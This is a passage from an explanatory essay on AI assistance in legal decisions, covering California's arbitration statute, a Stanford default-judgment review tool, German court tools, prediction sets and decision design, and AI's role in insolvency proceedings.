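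From 1 January 2027, a new California statute, Senate Bill 574, will prohibit arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. It will also bar them from relying on AI-generated information from outside the record unless they first make disclosures to the parties and, as far as practical, let the parties comment. The association opposed the bill, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 Proposes AI Regulations for Attorneys* (2026) concluded from an earlier version of the bill that arbitrations based in California could not use the AI arbitrator at all.

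The final statute does not define the decision-making process, and WilmerHale considers it unsettled whether human review can cure the AI's earlier involvement. The association could argue that the arbitrator's own process begins when she examines the AI's work, and that both parties agreed to this. A challenger would answer that analysing the issues is part of deciding them. The statute's wording seems to favour the challenger. But Horton warns that a categorical state ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with federal law, so the association would have a second defence.

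### One requirement at a time in Los Angeles

The review is easier to divide into small steps when the law lists what the claimant must prove. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6 per cent of debt-collection cases. Court staff receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in such cases each year. Many come from debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from lenders. Californian law requires debt buyers to document the debt even when nobody opposes them.

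*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* describes the Default Assistant, a tool that a Stanford team designed with the court's judges and research attorneys. It divides the review into seven requirements. The "charge-off" in the table is when the original lender wrote the debt off as a loss.

| Requirement | What the reviewer checks | Usual result of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of request and complaint | The company asks for no more than it claimed in its complaint | Smaller judgment |
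| Agreement to the debt | The file contains a contract, or a statement showing a purchase, payment or balance transfer | Amended complaint |
| Sworn declaration | Someone with personal knowledge of the records has signed a statement under penalty of perjury | Refusal |
| Charge-off balance | Sworn evidence supports the amount owed at charge-off | Amended complaint |
| Last payment and time limit | Sworn evidence supports the date of the last payment, and the company sued within four years of it | Refusal if too late, otherwise an amended complaint |
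| Debtor's address | Sworn evidence supports the debtor's name and last known address | Amended complaint |
| Chain of title | Sworn evidence shows every sale of the debt since charge-off | Refusal if the evidence is missing |

The software converts the filings into searchable text and retrieves the pages that seem most relevant to each question. A language model (GPT-4.1 in the study) then picks out the relevant sentences and tables. The software looks for each passage in the original file, discards any it can't find, and replaces the rest with exact copies from the file. After this check, the model answers "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and explains why, with the passages attached.

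For example, the assistant might answer that the complaint gives the date of the last payment as 4 December 2022, and quote the sentence from page 2. The reviewer can open the page to read the sentence in context, and then records her own answer. Because the software finds the evidence before the model writes the explanation, the model can't support its answer with an invented quotation. But the assistant can still miss a page, or quote a real sentence that doesn't prove the point.

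Each recommendation is still a single answer, and a hurried reviewer could accept all seven without opening a page. The advantage over a draft award is that she knows exactly what to check and where to look. A mistake about the address is also confined to the address, whereas a mistake early in a draft award can affect everything after it.

This method would suit only part of the joiner's dispute. The software could check whether and when the shopkeeper complained in writing, and quote the message, but it could not settle how to read the clause.

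### What the court had missed

Before testing the assistant, the researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had already granted default judgment to a debt buyer. Of these, 4 per cent had defects that should have led to refusal, such as a claim filed too late. Ten per cent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32 per cent had errors that the company should have corrected first. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had refused none, although six had defects serious enough for refusal.

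If the 4 per cent held for 30,000 requests, the court would wrongly grant about 1,200 judgments a year. The estimate is rough because it rests on about eight cases. It also depends on the judgment of law students who worked as research assistants and followed detailed instructions. For each requirement, the researchers used the majority answer of three people. Pairs of them agreed on the charge-off balance 92 per cent of the time, but most files have no defect, so much of that agreement could come from chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would produce.

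Still, a court official had reviewed each of these files. The officials were checking the companies' papers, not AI output, so automation bias cannot explain the errors. A checkpoint can fail simply because the reviewer has too little time, a problem that existed before the software and carries over to its use.

### The study with 66 law students

The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and put them in separate rooms, with or without the assistant. Each student had at most ten minutes to review each of 12 cases. The students with the assistant were 6.0 per cent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 per cent faster. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88 to about 94 per cent, so the error rate fell by nearly half.

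The assistant helped most where a reviewer has to search many pages for one fact. Students who used it made 62 per cent fewer errors on the charge-off balance, 48 per cent fewer on the address, and 47 per cent fewer on the last payment and time limit. It helped much less with the chain of title, which requires more reasoning. Six case reviews involved a defect in the chain, and both groups missed half of these defects.

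The court's problem is that it grants requests it should refuse, but much of the improvement came from assisted students rejecting fewer valid requests. In the 11 case reviews where refusal was correct, unaided students rejected eight requests and assisted students nine. The gain was larger for excessive amounts, where assisted students caught 17 of 18 errors and unaided students caught 11. The researchers suggest that the unaided students were more inclined to reject requests than court staff are, which would have hidden some of the benefit of assistance.

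The study also measured over-reliance by comparing how assisted and unaided students handled the cases in which the assistant was wrong. Assisted students caught most of its mistakes, but on several requirements they accepted some wrong answers in cases that unaided students had got right. The numbers were small, and the students gained more from the assistant's correct answers than they lost through its wrong ones, although the assistant made things worse for debtors in the affected cases.

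The assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements. Students working with it did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven, but that difference was not statistically significant. The accuracy results are therefore a good reason to use the assistant but only a weak one to keep a person involved. The stronger reasons for keeping a person are still authority and answerability.

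The conditions were also easier than those at the court. Students had up to ten minutes per case, while the court's research attorneys average four. The students worked from a checklist, which the court does not normally use and which may have improved both groups' results. On the other hand, they were new to the task. They used the assistant for only a few hours, which is too short to show whether growing trust in it would make them careless.

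The designers found almost no difference in the assistant's accuracy when they changed defendants' names to suggest another race or gender. They are less confident about adapting the tool to changes in court practice. Some of the court's judges are considering a stricter approach to hearsay, for example, and building the current requirements into software makes such changes harder to make. The team plans a year-long study at the court, which should show much more about how well the checkpoint works in practice.

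### What a checkpoint needs

Time is the first condition because the others are of little use without it. A case file in Los Angeles has about 55 pages, so an attorney who has four minutes to verify more than a dozen statutory requirements can spend a little over four seconds on each page. The research assistants who did the audit took 14.1 minutes per case on average. Experienced staff might be faster, since they know the forms and would not have to record every detail for a study, but four minutes is still too short to read the evidence.

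Spending ten more minutes on each of 30,000 requests would take about 5,000 hours a year, the work of roughly three full-time reviewers. For the largest trial court in the United States, that seems a small increase in staff to avoid perhaps a thousand wrongful judgments. The assistant would reduce the extra time needed. The study's averages imply that checking all seven requirements takes about 5.8 minutes without it and 4.3 minutes with it, which is close to what the court already spends. If the court then used the time saved to assign each attorney more files, the benefit could quickly disappear.

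A checkpoint also needs a rule for what happens when the reviewer runs out of time. In the study, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. In a real court, the debt buyer would then win on every point the reviewer never reached. The court should not enter judgment until someone has checked every requirement.

The reviewer also needs access to the complete file as well as the passages the AI selected. Quotations let her confirm what the software found, but she has to search the file herself to find what it missed. She needs the same access to legal sources. The Quebec arbitrator could have found out that his authorities did not exist by trying to look them up.

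Reviewers need to be able to use their power to reject. An arbitrator is allowed to rewrite the whole draft award, but if doing so meant several unpaid days and a missed deadline, she would have a strong incentive to approve anything that looked defensible. The institution should therefore pay for a rewritten award and allow time for it. In the Los Angeles tool, rejecting an answer takes one click, but that helps only if judges support the attorneys who send requests back. None of the 92 requests was refused, which suggests that reviewers at the court had got out of the habit of saying no.

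Finally, someone has to keep a record of the AI's original output and of each change, including who made it and why. With such a record, the question in LaPaglia's case could have been resolved without asking a chatbot. Arbitrators may object that their deliberations are confidential, and parties should indeed not be able to read every draft. The institution could keep the record sealed unless a court asks for it, and publish only overall figures.

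Those figures would be hard to interpret on their own. If arbitrators changed 3 per cent of drafts, the drafts might be excellent or the arbitrators might not be reading them. To tell the difference, the institution would need independent people to decide a random sample of finished cases again from the original documents, without seeing the AI's drafts, much as the Stanford team did with the 188 default judgments.

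## Presenting options instead of a single answer

An arbitrator who receives a finished draft award can finish the case by agreeing with it, and has to look for reasons to reject it. If the software instead gave her two or three possible outcomes, with the grounds for each, she would have to choose between them, which means finding out how they differ.

These options can come from standard passages that judges write in advance, from software that collects the evidence for and against each possible answer, or from a statistical method that turns a model's probabilities into a short list. German courts have tried using standard passages. Researchers have tested the other two methods, but on tasks far removed from law.

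### Prepared passages for mass claims

German courts receive huge numbers of nearly identical claims. A document from Landtag NRW, the state parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, cites 125,000 air-passenger cases nationwide in 2023, 80 per cent more than the year before. About 37,300 of them went to the local court in Cologne, where Lufthansa is based.

The local court in Frankfurt tried out a tool called FraUKe (short for "Frankfurt electronic judgment configurator"). It analyses the parties' submissions, extracts key data and suggests ready-made passages for the judgment. Suppose a passenger arrived four hours late on a 1,200-kilometre flight and claims 250 euros, the flat rate under EU law at the time. The airline blames a storm, which is a defence if the airline could not reasonably have avoided the delay.

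The software would first pick out the flight number, the distance, the length of the delay and the defence. It could then offer the judge two passages, one dismissing the claim because the storm caused the delay, and the other awarding 250 euros because the airline has not proved that it did. The judge would pick one, adapt it and add any details specific to the case.

"Suggesting text modules" could mean showing the judge both passages, which gives her options to choose from. It could also mean showing her only the passage that judges used in similar cases, which gives her a single answer, even though it is only a paragraph long.

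OLGA, the assistant for diesel cases, addresses the different problem of sorting thousands of appeals. Thousands of car owners sued manufacturers over emissions, and many of the appeals went to the higher regional court in Stuttgart. IBM, which developed OLGA, reports in its slides *KI basierte Massenverarbeitung in der Justiz* (2024) that the court had a backlog of more than 13,000 appeals and four panels of judges working on nothing else. A parliamentary document from Landtag NRW also gives about 13,000 for November 2022. The court had already prepared orders for the typical categories of case, but matching each appeal to its category by hand took a lot of time.

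OLGA helps sort the appeals into categories. People wrote the text of each possible order, and the software helps find the one that fits. The judge's real choice is therefore which category an appeal belongs in. If the category is wrong, the order will be well written but meant for a different kind of case.

*Grundlagenpapier KI 2026* (2026), a paper by the presidents of Germany's highest regional courts and its Federal Court of Justice, describes the current state of these tools.

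| Tool | Where | What the judge gets | Status in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FraUKe | Frankfurt local court | Help with processing cases and wording judgments | Project completed; the tool was a demonstrator |
| OLGA | Stuttgart and Karlsruhe higher regional courts | Help with diesel appeals | In live operation |
| MAKI | Lower Saxony, with five other states | Summaries and side-by-side comparisons of what is in the file | In testing and development |
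| Air-passenger pilot | Erding local court, Bavaria | A draft judgment for selected types of case | Pilot |

The Erding pilot produces a draft judgment, which is a single answer rather than a set of options. The software also takes its data from the claim, so the draft starts from the passenger's account. The judge has to make sure the airline's defence gets the same attention.

There is little evidence of results. IBM, which developed OLGA, has claimed that it cuts processing time by more than half, but this figure measures only speed. A proper evaluation would also count the appeals that ended up in the wrong category and the orders that judges had to rewrite.

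Prepared passages are easier to check than text from a language model. A judge can check a passage carefully once and reuse it unchanged, without having to look for newly invented precedents in every case. The court presidents generally prefer rule-based software for this kind of reason, and would limit language models to preparatory work.

But a new ruling can suddenly make a passage out of date. Until 2023, German courts rejected many diesel claims because the buyer could not show that the manufacturer had caused the harm intentionally. In March that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the emissions rules also protect individual buyers, and in June Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that negligence could be enough for compensation, usually 5 to 15 per cent of the purchase price. An order prepared before those rulings could now deny a buyer compensation he is legally owed. Correcting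 the passage fixes every later case in the category, but someone must first notice that it is out of date.

In a 2022 resolution, *Beschluss der 74. Jahrestagung zum Einsatz kuenstlicher Intelligenz*, the court presidents concluded that Germany's constitution requires more transparency from software that proposes decisions to judges. Text modules that contain the reasons for a result surely count as proposals, and the European Commission's draft guidelines treat a combined tool of this kind as high-risk.

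The presidents' 2026 paper also describes the "default effect", a psychological problem that choosing from passages does not remove. People tend to keep what is already there, even when changing it would take little effort. Automation bias depends on trusting the machine, but the default effect also influences people who are sceptical of it. The court presidents warn that an option already put into words sets an anchor, and that departing from it feels like work. A judge with forty air-passenger cases on her desk may distrust FraUKe and still leave its paragraph unchanged.

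### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that decision software should stop giving recommendations. He argues that explaining a recommendation comes too late, because the person is already thinking about the machine's answer. He contrasts two imaginary advisers, Bluster, who tells you what to do and then justifies it, and Prudence, who asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller calls software that works like Prudence "evaluative AI".

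In the joiner's case, the judge might begin with the hypothesis that the fitting was poor. The software would show her the evidence for it, a photograph of a bracket coming away from the wall, and the evidence against it, the joiner's account of the paint tins. She would then ask about overloading and get the evidence on that. The software would not rank the two explanations.

The judge could also enter her own hypothesis, for example that bad fitting and heavy tins both played a part. This is a large advantage over a fixed list, but only for a judge who thinks of the missing possibility herself.

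Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built a version of this for *Towards the New XAI*, using a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e, it is

weight = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ].

The fraction compares how often the evidence appears when the hypothesis is true with how often it appears when the hypothesis is false. Suppose photographs show loose brackets in 60 per cent of cases of poor fitting and 20 per cent of other cases. The ratio is 3 and its natural logarithm, the weight, is about 1.1, so a photograph of loose brackets supports poor fitting. If heavy tins are visible in 30 per cent of poor-fitting cases and 60 per cent of the others, the ratio is 0.5 and the weight is about −0.7, which counts against poor fitting.

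The two weights add up to 0.4, so together the photographs multiply the odds of poor fitting, relative to the alternatives, by about 1.5. Adding the weights is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know the cause. Showing the total on the screen is also a design problem, because it gives the judge a recommendation again, in the form of a number.

In the experiment, people estimated a house's price bracket. Some saw a recommendation with an explanation, some saw only an explanation, and some saw the evidence for and against each bracket. The last group made more accurate decisions and relied less on the model when it was wrong, but they were also slightly more likely to reject the model when it was right.

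A court might well accept that trade-off, since a judge who works out the answer herself can at least give her own reasons. But house prices suit the method unusually well, because each house has a known price and the weights can be calculated from a large set of past sales. There are no such statistics for sagging shelves. In a legal version, a language model would probably choose and word the evidence, and by choosing what to include it would do much of the weighing where the judge couldn't see it.

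*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts and colleagues, 2025) describes a small study with 21 participants who made investment decisions. One assistant recommended changes to their portfolios, while the other commented on reasoning the participants had written. The commenting assistant fitted better into people's own thinking and led to slightly better results, but the recommending assistant took less effort to use and gave people more ideas that were new to them. This suggests a limit to evaluative AI, since an assistant that starts from the judge's own hypotheses may not help much if the judge has misunderstood the whole case.

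### How to build a prediction set

A prediction set is a list of outcomes built to contain the correct one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90 per cent. The usual method, conformal prediction, works with any model that gives a probability for each outcome.

Suppose a court has 99 finished cases and a model that was trained without them. The model forecasts four possible outcomes (allow the claim, allow it in part, dismiss it or adjourn).

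1. For each past case, take the probability the model gave to the outcome that actually occurred, and subtract it from 1. If the court dismissed a claim and the model had given dismissal 0.70, the score is 0.30. A high score means that the result surprised the model.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an error rate, here 10 per cent. Multiply the number of cases plus one by the share you want to get right, so 100 × 0.9 = 90. The 90th smallest score is the threshold. Say it is 0.75.
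4. For a new case, calculate 1 minus the probability for every possible outcome, and keep each outcome whose score is no higher than the threshold.

| Outcome | Probability | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.48 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Allow in part | 0.30 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Dismiss | 0.16 | 0.84 | No |
| Adjourn | 0.06 | 0.94 | No |

The judge sees "allow" and "allow in part".

The method works because of how the scores rank. If the new case comes from the same mix of cases as the 99 old ones, the score for its true outcome is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the threshold, so the true outcome stays in the set. Even with a poor model, the sets contain the true outcome 90 per cent of the time, but they are larger because the model produces high scores and therefore a high threshold.

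The size of the prediction set also indicates how uncertain the model is. A large set means that the model can't distinguish well between the outcomes. If the model gives "allow" a probability of 0.85, no other outcome passes the threshold, and the set contains only "allow". Prediction sets therefore give the judge options when the model is uncertain, but only a single answer when it is confident, even if that answer is wrong.

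### What the 90 per cent refers to

The guarantee is an average over cases, so it is much less informative about the particular case before the judge. In the example, the two outcomes on the list have a combined probability of 0.78. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the list will omit the actual outcome in 22 per cent of cases like this one, more than twice the stated error rate. Easier cases, in which the list nearly always contains the outcome, bring the average error rate back down.

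The same thing can happen to whole groups. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are routine, and the list is right for 95 per cent of them, or 855. The other 100 are unusual, and the list is right for 45 of them. The list is then right for 900 of the 1,000 claims, as promised, but wrong for more than half of the unusual ones, which are the claims for which people most need a judge.

With only 99 past cases, the threshold depends partly on chance. A different 99 would give a slightly different threshold, and the long-run rate could easily be 87 or 93 per cent.

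The calculation also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. That can quickly stop being true, as the diesel rulings of 2023 show. After those rulings, the guarantee attached to a threshold calculated from 2022 judgments would no longer have applied, and the judge's screen would not have shown this.

The most serious difficulty for courts is that the algorithm counts an outcome as correct because a court reached it. In Los Angeles, the court had refused none of the sampled requests for default judgment, not even the seriously defective ones. A model calibrated on those decisions would almost certainly leave "refuse" off every list. It would easily meet its 90 per cent target while helping the court repeat its mistake. To avoid this, independent people would have to decide the calibration cases again, and on an open question of law they may disagree too.

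### Experiments with prediction sets

None of the main experiments used legal decisions. The participants mostly named objects in pictures or did other tasks with a known right answer.

In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2023), Straitouri, Wang and colleagues assumed that people are bad at knowing when to trust a model. To take that decision away, they required the person to choose from a set of options supplied by the model. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2024), Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested this with 2,751 participants, who sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories. Participants who had to choose from the set were more accurate than those who could go outside it.

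This is probably because people who chose answers outside the list were wrong more often than the list was. That is a good reason to restrict people to the list when they are sorting pictures. A court could hardly do the same, because the software would then have made a binding decision to rule out dismissal before the judge opened the file. Courts would have to let judges choose options outside the list, an approach that worked less well in the study.

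Average accuracy also doesn't show how often the list itself causes an error. Someone who would have given the right answer alone cannot give it if the list omits it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) presents a way to cap how often this happens, and finds that a lower cap can reduce overall accuracy. In court, the people harmed would be litigants who would have won before a judge without the software, and they would probably want to know the cap.

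*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial in which participants identified objects in images, emotions in short texts, and types of names in sentences. One group had no help, one saw a list of possible answers of fixed length, and one saw a prediction set, a list whose length varied with the model's uncertainty. Participants were free to ignore the lists. Both kinds of list contained the right answer equally often, yet people with the variable list were more accurate. Its length seems to have helped them judge when to be careful.

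The benefit depends on how hard the task is. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* that, for easy images, prediction sets were no better than showing only the model's top answer, and sometimes worse. The sets helped most with images unlike those the model was trained on, especially when the set was small.

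*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2025), a later paper by Cresswell and colleagues, found that giving people lists of possible answers can also be unfair, because the lists improved participants' decisions more for some groups than for others. Making the lists about equally long for every group reduced this gap, but the obvious remedy of making them contain the right answer equally often for every group widened it. If poorer defendants' files are thinner, for example, the model may need longer lists to include the right answer 90 per cent of the time for them, and longer lists help the judge less.

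Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) studied a series of decisions instead of single answers in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*. The 1,600 participants played a game about containing wildfires, and the software limited the moves they could make. They did about 30 per cent better than people playing alone and slightly better than the AI alone, whereas people working with an AI often do worse than the AI would by itself. However, the result comes from the locked version of the design and from a game with a score.

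The design in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) looks more suitable for courts. The person first lists the outcomes she considers possible. The software may then add outcomes she missed or remove some of hers, with limits on how often it removes a correct one. A court could allow only additions. If a judge had listed 1,400 and 2,000 euros, the software could then suggest other amounts but not remove either of hers.

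### How a list can steer the choice

The easiest way to steer a judge is to leave out an option, such as the possibility that the fitting and the paint share the blame. Prediction sets tend to leave out rare outcomes, because these rarely pass the threshold. In the example, "adjourn" was the first option dropped, with a probability of 0.06. But if the photographs don't show what was on the shelves, it may be best to adjourn and ask for better ones.

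The order of the options matters too. Joanne Miller and Krosnick (1998), in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, compared votes in Ohio, where the order of names differs between precincts. Order affected about half of the races, nearly always in favour of the candidate listed first, by 2.5 percentage points on average. A judge who has read the file knows far more than a voter who doesn't recognise either name, so the effect on her should be smaller. But if the options are sorted by probability, she will soon work that out and have another reason to prefer the first one. Sorting them by amount, or in the order the legal questions arise, would remove that reason.

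A weak option can also make a similar one look better. In *Context-Dependence in Legal Decision Making*, Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky (1996) gave people the same legal case with different menus of verdicts or settlements. An option became more popular when it was in the middle of the menu or when the menu included a similar but clearly inferior alternative. In the joiner's case, adding "800 euros, because the shopkeeper also lost customers" would turn 1,400 into the moderate choice, even if nobody had offered evidence of lost customers. The software can have this effect without recommending 1,400, and a log of its output would show only three options.

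Giving every option equally good arguments creates false balance. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed people how many experts took each side of a question. Some participants also read one comment from each side, and they were worse at distinguishing questions on which experts agreed from questions on which they were divided, even with the numbers in front of them. Language models worsen this problem because they can produce a fluent argument for almost anything. If the shopkeeper had never complained, a system told to present two sides might still produce an argument for him.

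Options also take time to read. Three options with 250 words of grounds each take about three minutes at an ordinary pace, and the research attorneys in Los Angeles have four minutes for a case. That leaves one minute for the evidence, which is worse than having no list, so a court should save options for points that are really in dispute.

### What would make it a real choice

The list needs a "none of these" option, with space for the judge to write her own outcome. Choosing it should take no more clicks, approvals or explanations than choosing any other option. A court can test whether the option works by giving judges files from finished cases in a training exercise and leaving the correct outcome off the list. If most of them still pick one of the listed outcomes, the option isn't working.

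Each option also needs its own grounds, with links to the documents and the strongest objection to it, so that the options don't look equally well supported when they aren't. The software should be able to report that it found no support for an option, or the grounds will themselves create this false balance.

It helps to list the disputed points instead of the final results. The joiner gets 1,400 euros if the shopkeeper wins on both the deadline and the fitting, and 2,000 otherwise. Suppose a model gives the shopkeeper a 60 per cent chance of winning on each point, and the two points are independent. He then has a 36 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.6) of winning on both, so a list of results would show 2,000 euros as the more likely outcome. But a judge who finds for the shopkeeper on both points must award 1,400. The list could therefore push her away from the answer that follows from her own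 findings.

Finally, the judge should record a view before she sees any options. Noti and Chen (2022) tested something close to this in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, with 1,096 online participants. Each participant estimated how likely each of 50 real defendants was to commit another crime or miss a court date if released before trial. The researchers knew the outcomes and scored each estimate as 1 minus the square of the error, so a 30 per cent estimate for a defendant who did either scores 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

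People without advice averaged 0.719, while those who recorded their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, and could then revise it, averaged 0.770. In an earlier experiment that Noti and Chen build on, this order had produced the most accurate human predictions of all the formats tested.

Bad advice could still mislead people. Noti and Chen reanalysed the earlier data and found that in 36 per cent of predictions the person's first estimate was better than the algorithm's. In about a third of those, or roughly one in nine of all predictions, seeing the algorithm's figure made the person's final estimate worse.

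People who have already committed to an answer may also stop listening to advice. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80, so participants would have done better to copy it every time. They came closer to that score, reaching 0.781, when Noti and Chen used software that checked each person's estimate and gave advice only when it was likely to help, which was in 37 per cent of cases. Participants took much more notice of this rarer advice.

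The higher score came with a different mix of mistakes. People with the selective advice wrongly rated far fewer defendants as risky than people with no advice did (23 per cent against 53), but they missed more of those who went on to break the terms (51 per cent against 36). Whether that is an improvement is a value judgment, as is the choice of a threshold for "high risk".

Selective advice would also be awkward in court because a judge would soon learn that silence means the software has found no problem, so silence would become a recommendation too. The simpler order, in which she writes down her own view before seeing the options, avoids this. The experiment tested a single risk score and not a list, and none of the participants had to give reasons. But the step takes little time. In the joiner's case the judge would write one line, such as "1,400, message in time, not sure about the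 paint", and then open the list to see how the options deal with the paint.

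## Which insolvency decisions stay with people

A judge makes the whole decision, so she can write down her own view before she opens a list of options. In an insolvency, the practitioner, the creditors and the court each decide part of the case, and they often want different things.

Suppose the joiner fitted his shelves for a company that runs a chain of paint shops. The company owes 6 million euros to a bank and 4 million to suppliers, landlords and tradesmen, including the 2,000 the joiner claims. The bank's loan is secured, which here means the bank has first claim on everything the company owns. The other creditors are unsecured and share what is left. The company can no longer pay its bills, so its directors file for insolvency.

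The table follows the case roughly as English law would. Other countries divide the work differently.

| Step | Who decides | What AI can prepare | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the case | The court, unless filing alone is enough | A check for missing documents | Whether the papers are true |
| Choosing the practitioner | Directors, creditors or the court | A shortlist by experience | Conflicts of interest |
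| Admitting claims | The practitioner, or the court if a creditor objects | A match of claims with invoices and accounts | Disputed debts and missing records |
| Reviewing earlier payments | The practitioner decides whether to sue, and the court rules | A list of unusual payments | The explanations, and whether a lawsuit is worth its cost |
| Choosing the outcome | The practitioner proposes, and creditors often vote | A forecast for each option | Who should bear the risk |
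| Approving a restructuring | The court, where the law requires it | A comparison with the alternatives | Fairness to creditors who voted against |
| Paying the creditors | The practitioner | Each creditor's share | The ranking of disputed claims |
| Releasing the practitioner from liability | Creditors, the court or the government | A record of the practitioner's work | Whether she acted properly |

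### Opening the case and choosing the practitioner

In the United States, a company's own petition opens the case at once. Many other countries make a court check the petition first, which can take months. Gurrea-Martínez (2025), in *The Digitalization of Insolvency Proceedings*, cites an average of 133 days in India, where the law allows 14.

Colombia has given part of this check to AI. The government body that handles insolvency cases uses a tool that checks whether each petition is complete by comparing it with a public database. If something is missing, the tool drafts a request for it, which a judge verifies and signs. The average wait has fallen from five months in 2021 to 10 days for complete petitions and 45 days for incomplete ones.

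The AI may not account for all the time saved, because the same platform also moved document filing online. A petition can also be complete but false. Software can easily detect that the paint company left out a bank statement, but it can't as easily detect that the company valued its unsold paint at twice what anyone would pay. Countries could also save the time without AI by opening cases automatically and letting courts end the abusive ones later, an alternative Gurrea-Martínez also describes.

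In Colombia and Lithuania, an algorithm also picks the insolvency practitioner from a register, based on qualifications and experience. The aim is to stop practitioners from favouring whoever appointed them and, in some countries, to prevent corruption in the courts. Gurrea-Martínez would let creditors replace the algorithm's choice with someone else. This is a sensible check, since creditors lose money if the practitioner does the job badly.

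### Claims and incomplete records

The practitioner then has to work out what the company owes and to whom. If 600 creditors send in claims, software might match 540 of the claims with the company's accounts and leave the other 60 for a person.

The joiner's claim would be among the 60. He claims 2,000 euros, but the accounts show 1,400 because someone deducted the amount quoted for repairs. The software can find the difference, but it can't tell from the accounts whether the deduction was justified, and the employee who made it may have left months ago. Records are often poor in a failing company because nobody has had the time or money to maintain them.

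However, a full investigation would be hard to justify. If unsecured creditors receive 25 cents for each euro they are owed, the disputed 600 euros are worth 150 euros to the joiner, less than many practitioners would charge for an hour. English rules already let a practitioner treat a debt of up to £1,000 as proved if it appears in the company's own records. The government is now asking whether to raise that limit, according to Pinsent Masons' *Insolvency rule review focuses on efficiency and technological advancement*. A higher limit might save as much work as an AI tool, and creditors could see exactly how it affects them.

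For larger disputed claims, software that always accepted the debtor company's accounts would be consistently unfair to creditors, because the accounts give the company's own version of what it owes. Every tradesman whose invoice the company had cut without good reason would lose the difference. The practitioner could at least have the software list all the claims the company had reduced, so that she can check for a pattern.

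### Payments made before the insolvency

Practitioners often lack the time and money to investigate what happened before a company failed, and Gurrea-Martínez expects AI-assisted document review to help. Suppose the software finds that the paint company paid 150,000 euros to a director's brother seven weeks before the filing. The payment might have repaid a genuine loan, or the director might have been moving money out of the creditors' reach. The practitioner has to read any loan agreement and question the director and his brother.

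She also has to decide whether to sue. A lawsuit that costs 60,000 euros and has a 50 per cent chance of success brings an expected gain of 15,000 euros if the brother can definitely pay. If there is only a 70 per cent chance that he could pay after losing, the expected recovery falls to 52,500 euros, and the creditors should expect to lose 7,500. The software may be able to estimate the chance of success from similar cases, but the chance of payment depends on the brother's finances, which it may have no information about.

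A UK government consultation proposes to change the burden of proof for some payments of this kind. Symes and Seed, in *Corporate Enforcement Reform*, warn that new liabilities do not necessarily get money to creditors. The same consultation would have a government minister, rather than the court, make the first decision on whether to ban a director. Officials separate from the investigating team would handle that decision, and the director could appeal to a tribunal.

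The Insolvency Service, the government agency responsible for insolvency policy and enforcement, is meanwhile setting up a 50-person taskforce that will use AI to find directors who liquidate companies to avoid tax. Ingham (2026), in *Insolvency Service turns to AI in crackdown on rogue directors*, puts the scale of this practice at £800 million. If the government makes both changes, software could help select a director for investigation and an official could ban him, with an independent judge involved only if he appealed. The director would need to know what the software had flagged in order to explain it.

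### Sell or restructure

The main decision is what to do with the business. The practitioner of the paint company has three possibilities:

- Liquidation, which means closing the shops and selling the stock and equipment, would raise 5.0 million euros.
- A buyer has offered 7.0 million for the whole business as a going concern, with the shops still open.
- In a restructuring, the company would keep trading and pay its debts over a longer period. Creditors would recover 9.0 million if this worked and 3.5 million if it failed.

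The software gives the restructuring a 60 per cent chance of success, so the restructuring's expected value is 0.6 × 9.0 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 6.8 million. A system designed to produce a single answer would recommend the sale, because its value of 7.0 million is higher.

An option table also shows who gets the money. The figures are in millions of euros and exclude the costs of the procedure and claims that by law must be paid first, such as certain wages and taxes.

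| Option | Total | Bank | Unsecured creditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidation | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Sale | 7.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Restructuring succeeds | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Restructuring fails | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Restructuring, expected | 6.8 | 5.0 | 1.8 |

The bank recovers its 6.0 million in full from the sale. It would get no more from a successful restructuring and would lose 2.5 million if the plan failed. The unsecured creditors are certain to get 1.0 million from the sale, and restructuring would replace that with a 60 per cent chance of 3.0 million. Selling is better for the creditors as a whole, but it is also what the bank wants.

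If p is the chance of success, the restructuring is worth 3.5 + 5.5p million in total, which exceeds the buyer's 7.0 million once p is above about 64 per cent. The unsecured creditors gain from restructuring on average once p exceeds one third, but the bank prefers the sale unless success is certain. A more accurate forecast would therefore not end the disagreement, though it would show which side's preference costs the creditors money overall.

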